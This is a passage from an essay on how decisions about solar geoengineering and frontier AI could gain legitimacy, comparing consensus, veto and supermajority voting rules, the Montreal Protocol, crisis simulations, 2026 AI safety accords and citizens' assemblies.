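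Defenders of a veto can reply that failing to prevent harm is different from causing it. This argument works fairly well for AI, because a developer that declines to build a more capable model does not cause the diseases that the model might have helped cure. It works less well for the climate, because industrial countries caused most of the warming. A rich government that kept emitting while it vetoed stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would be partly responsible for the harm that SAI might have prevented.

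Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, lead author on the work that the University of Amsterdam summarises, answers that SAI would respond to one experiment on the climate with a second, and would make it easier to continue the emissions behind the first. Emitters have a duty to stop emitting before they consider dimming the sun. But if they fail in that duty, people suffering from the heat still have a claim to relief.

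Another reply is that people can get many of the benefits in safer ways. Narrow AI systems may find some treatments without anyone training a more capable general model. Waiting also keeps the choice open, whereas SAI could commit several generations to maintaining it. But some people would die during the delay, so the numbers matter. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Consent cannot settle whether to delay, because some people have not consented to the delay and others have not consented to the risk of going ahead.

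Unanimous consent therefore can't be required, but a weaker requirement can be defended. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, those who decide owe the people at risk a share of the benefits and a fair system for making decisions. A company or a single government acting alone would almost certainly fail that test. A large group of states might pass it, depending on how they voted.

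### What consensus costs

The UN committee on outer space adopts its documents by consensus, meaning a text passes if no member objects. If each of its roughly 100 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Diplomats reach agreement much more often than that because they keep changing the text until nobody objects, but the changes usually weaken it.

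The committee worked on its guidelines for long-term sustainability from 2010 to 2019. Peter Martinez, who doubted the "global commons" label, chaired the working group. The committee adopted 21 voluntary guidelines and left out others on which members could not agree. The number of working satellites more than doubled in those nine years.

Consensus does not guarantee that states will accept the result, either. The committee also agreed on the Moon Agreement, but Martinez and Johnson note that the leading space powers never ratified it and that Saudi Arabia left it in 2024. The committee has produced no treaty since that agreement.

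Weak states still have good reason to value the consensus rule, though a veto protects them much better from bad agreements than from what others do. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without its main decision because the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. In a majority vote, larger countries could have ignored the Marshall Islands. But blocking the weak draft left the islands with no text, and emissions continued.

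### The vote that binds the losers

The parties to the Montreal Protocol do not need unanimous agreement to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, provided it also has the support of a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them.

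Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest consumers could block a decision. The parties agreed to replace this rule with the double majority in 1990, while they were trying to bring in India and China. The treaty now has 198 parties, of which nearly 150 count as developing. If all 198 voted, two-thirds would be 132, which the developing countries could reach alone. But a majority of the fifty or so richer parties must also agree, so about half of them can block a decision.

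States accepted this partly because the vote covers so little. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment rather than a vote of this kind, so a government knows when it joins which of its industries a future vote could affect. Payments to developing countries also made tighter limits less threatening. A party that can't accept the limits can leave with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, though it would then face the trade restrictions.

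The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so they have never needed to vote. The option to vote may still have mattered, because a government that expects to lose a vote has less reason to hold out and more reason to bargain over the details.

Negotiators could try a similar rule for limits on AI, requiring a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of the rest. But if only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. The rule would then bind dissenting states only if they hosted no frontier developers.

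### Weitzman's supermajority

Weitzman proposed a supermajority vote because SAI gives too much power to the state that wants the most cooling, while a unanimity rule gives too much to the state that wants the least. In a simplified version of his reasoning, ten states want 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0°C of cooling. They vote on each extra 0.1°C, and each state votes yes until the total reaches the amount it wants. Suppose too much cooling does three times as much harm per degree as too little. If the total is 0.3°C, a state that wanted 0.2°C suffers 0.3 units of harm, and one that wanted 0.4°C suffers 0.1.

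| Rule | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any state may act alone | 1.0°C | 13.5 |
| More than half must agree | 0.5°C | 4.5 |
| Three-quarters must agree | 0.3°C | 3.7 |
| All must agree | 0.1°C | 4.5 |

Under the three-quarters rule, the step to 0.3°C passes because eight states want at least that much. The step to 0.4°C fails because it has only seven votes. No other amount gives a smaller total loss. In general, if each degree too much does *u* of harm and each degree too little does *c*, the share of votes required should be *u*/(*u* + *c*), which here is 3/4. If both mistakes are equally bad, a simple majority is best.

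Under the formula, people who fear the side effects of SAI more than the heat should want a high threshold. But if too little cooling were three times as bad as too much, the threshold would fall to a quarter, and a minority of states could order cooling that most opposed. Governments would therefore fight over the threshold before they voted on anything else.

Governments would also have to agree beforehand on how to reduce the dose gradually. If support fell from 80% to 70% in the twentieth year and the programme lost its authority, grounding the aircraft would cause termination shock. No voting rule can make a free driver respect a vote it has lost, so governments would need some other way to do that.

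### Who speaks on solar geoengineering

African governments have the clearest common position on SRM of any large group of states. Their environment ministers called for a global mechanism for non-use at Addis Ababa in August 2023. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, counts this as the first of three African calls and urges European ministers to engage directly with African governments rather than just acknowledge their position.

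The position met its main test at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in early 2024. Switzerland proposed a resolution to create an expert group on SRM. African states, supported by Colombia, Mexico and some Pacific islands, wanted the text to favour non-use. The United States and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that resisted restrictive wording, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. Because governments insisted on consensus, they failed to create even an expert group, an outcome that benefits anyone who would prefer to have no rules.

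Africa's influence over SAI deployment depends heavily on the voting rule. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 member states. If deployment required a three-quarters majority, or 145 votes, the other 139 states could not authorise it without some African support. With no voting rule, African governments can do little more than protest, since none of them is among the ten states that Horton and colleagues think could carry out SAI.

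African governments don't speak for every African. Kwesi Quagraine's worry about losing research funding shows that some scientists think they need more evidence than a non-use agreement might let them gather. *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (2024), a survey of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries by Chad Baum and colleagues, found more support for these technologies in the Global South. But many respondents knew little about the subject beforehand, and a minister who has read the regional rainfall projections may have good reasons to disagree with those respondents.

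### Negotiations that failed on purpose, or nearly

The exercises ARIA funded give some idea of how a negotiation over SAI might go. One project produced four scenarios set in 2036. According to Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), researchers drew on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with a further 130 people, while 22 experts carried out a separate analysis. In one scenario, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether this is true. The report concludes that independent monitoring would be useful whatever a government thought of SAI, and that climate officials and security officials are discussing SAI separately.

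Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led the three crisis simulations. Each lasted two days, and the players had their own aims and red lines. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a British International Studies Association (BISA) conference abstract, describes the simulations as open-ended, whereas many others reward players for finding the best solution under fixed rules. The organisers did not steer anyone towards an ideal agreement.

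None of the groups agreed on a framework. ARIA reports that rivalry and sovereignty drove the talks more than concern about the climate did. The other players often overlooked the scientific representatives, particularly at the start, and misinformation made agreement harder. Players whose countries could not produce or check evidence themselves were unable to take part on equal terms.

The failure to agree is weak evidence about real diplomacy, because these talks lasted two days and their organisers wanted to find points of failure. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took nine months. The finding about evidence is more useful because it doesn't depend on how the talks ended. A government that has to take a rival's climate model on trust votes without being well informed, which is a practical reason for rich countries to fund research in other countries.

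### The accords on AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

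The companies consented to the accord, which makes them more likely to follow it, but the people at risk did not consent. Trump can claim to represent American voters, but Congress passed no law, and no other government signed. The procedure let the regulated companies help write their own obligations and keep meeting to set the standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord formalises industry self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only "a start". Good results could still give it some authority if the auditors are independent and publish enough for outsiders to judge.

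Amodei had been at the UN six days earlier, when the heads of major AI companies asked it to regulate their technology, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. The leaders of some smaller countries were already asking for something similar. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September with the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders wanted mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution.

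Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The companies promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods and faster warnings. But developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the declaration sets no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that it has no means of enforcement.

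Published lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The Canadian announcement left the declaration open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments.

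The nine states on the longer list have about 4% of the world's population. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so the Call covers two of the leading developers but neither of the governments that could force a frontier developer to keep its promises. The Call was more representative than the White House Accord, but mainly because the Accord's representation was very poor.

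Guterres wants a process that includes everyone. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

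The next day he told the Security Council that the UN already had two bodies to build on. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) identifies them as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. The panel might help with the problem ARIA's simulations exposed if poorer countries have people who can question its findings.

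Many of those countries want a share of AI's benefits as well as protection from its risks. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of chips funded jointly by governments, companies and charities. This demand is reasonable by Hansson's standard, since people who bear a risk should share in what it produces. However, the pools could complicate safety rules by enabling more places to train a dangerous model, unless they came with limits on what people could train.

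A UN framework would have the best claim to represent the people at risk, but the least power over those creating the risk. The Secretary-General cannot bind anyone. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but governments can ignore it, as Russia and China did with the one on anti-satellite tests. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. Smaller states can make it embarrassing for these two countries to refuse an agreement, and can have a draft ready to offer them if an accident changes their minds.

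### What polls and assemblies can authorise

Governments and campaigners often cite public opinion to claim legitimacy. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes strong public support a condition for lifting the prohibition it proposes. A survey is good evidence of sociological legitimacy, because it measures what people accept. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the country has five million people or 500 million.

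Survey results depend on the question asked. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. A question about delaying cures for cancer would probably have produced a different figure. Neither result would count as consent, because answering a survey does not commit anyone to anything, and the 30% who reject a risk have not consented to it just because 70% accept it.

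Citizens' assemblies deal with the lack of information. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, and give them time to question experts and debate. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. The government then held a referendum, and 66% voted for the change. The assembly improved the question and probably the debate, but the decision got its authority from the voters.

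A world assembly would represent people more evenly than diplomats do, but it could leave out those with the most to lose. The Global Assembly on climate change in 2021 had 100 members, or about one for every 80 million people. If a fair lottery filled an assembly of that size, the roughly 13 million people of the Pacific islands would get a seat in about one assembly out of six. Organisers can reserve places for them, but then someone has to decide which other groups should also have reserved places.

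Irish voters could turn an assembly's advice into a decision because they shared a constitution and could vote in a referendum. The world has no common constitution or global referendum, so a global assembly on SAI or AI would have to send its recommendations to the same governments that had failed to agree. Those governments might find it easier to compromise if they knew what an informed cross-section of the public would accept, especially if they had promised beforehand to vote on the recommendations.
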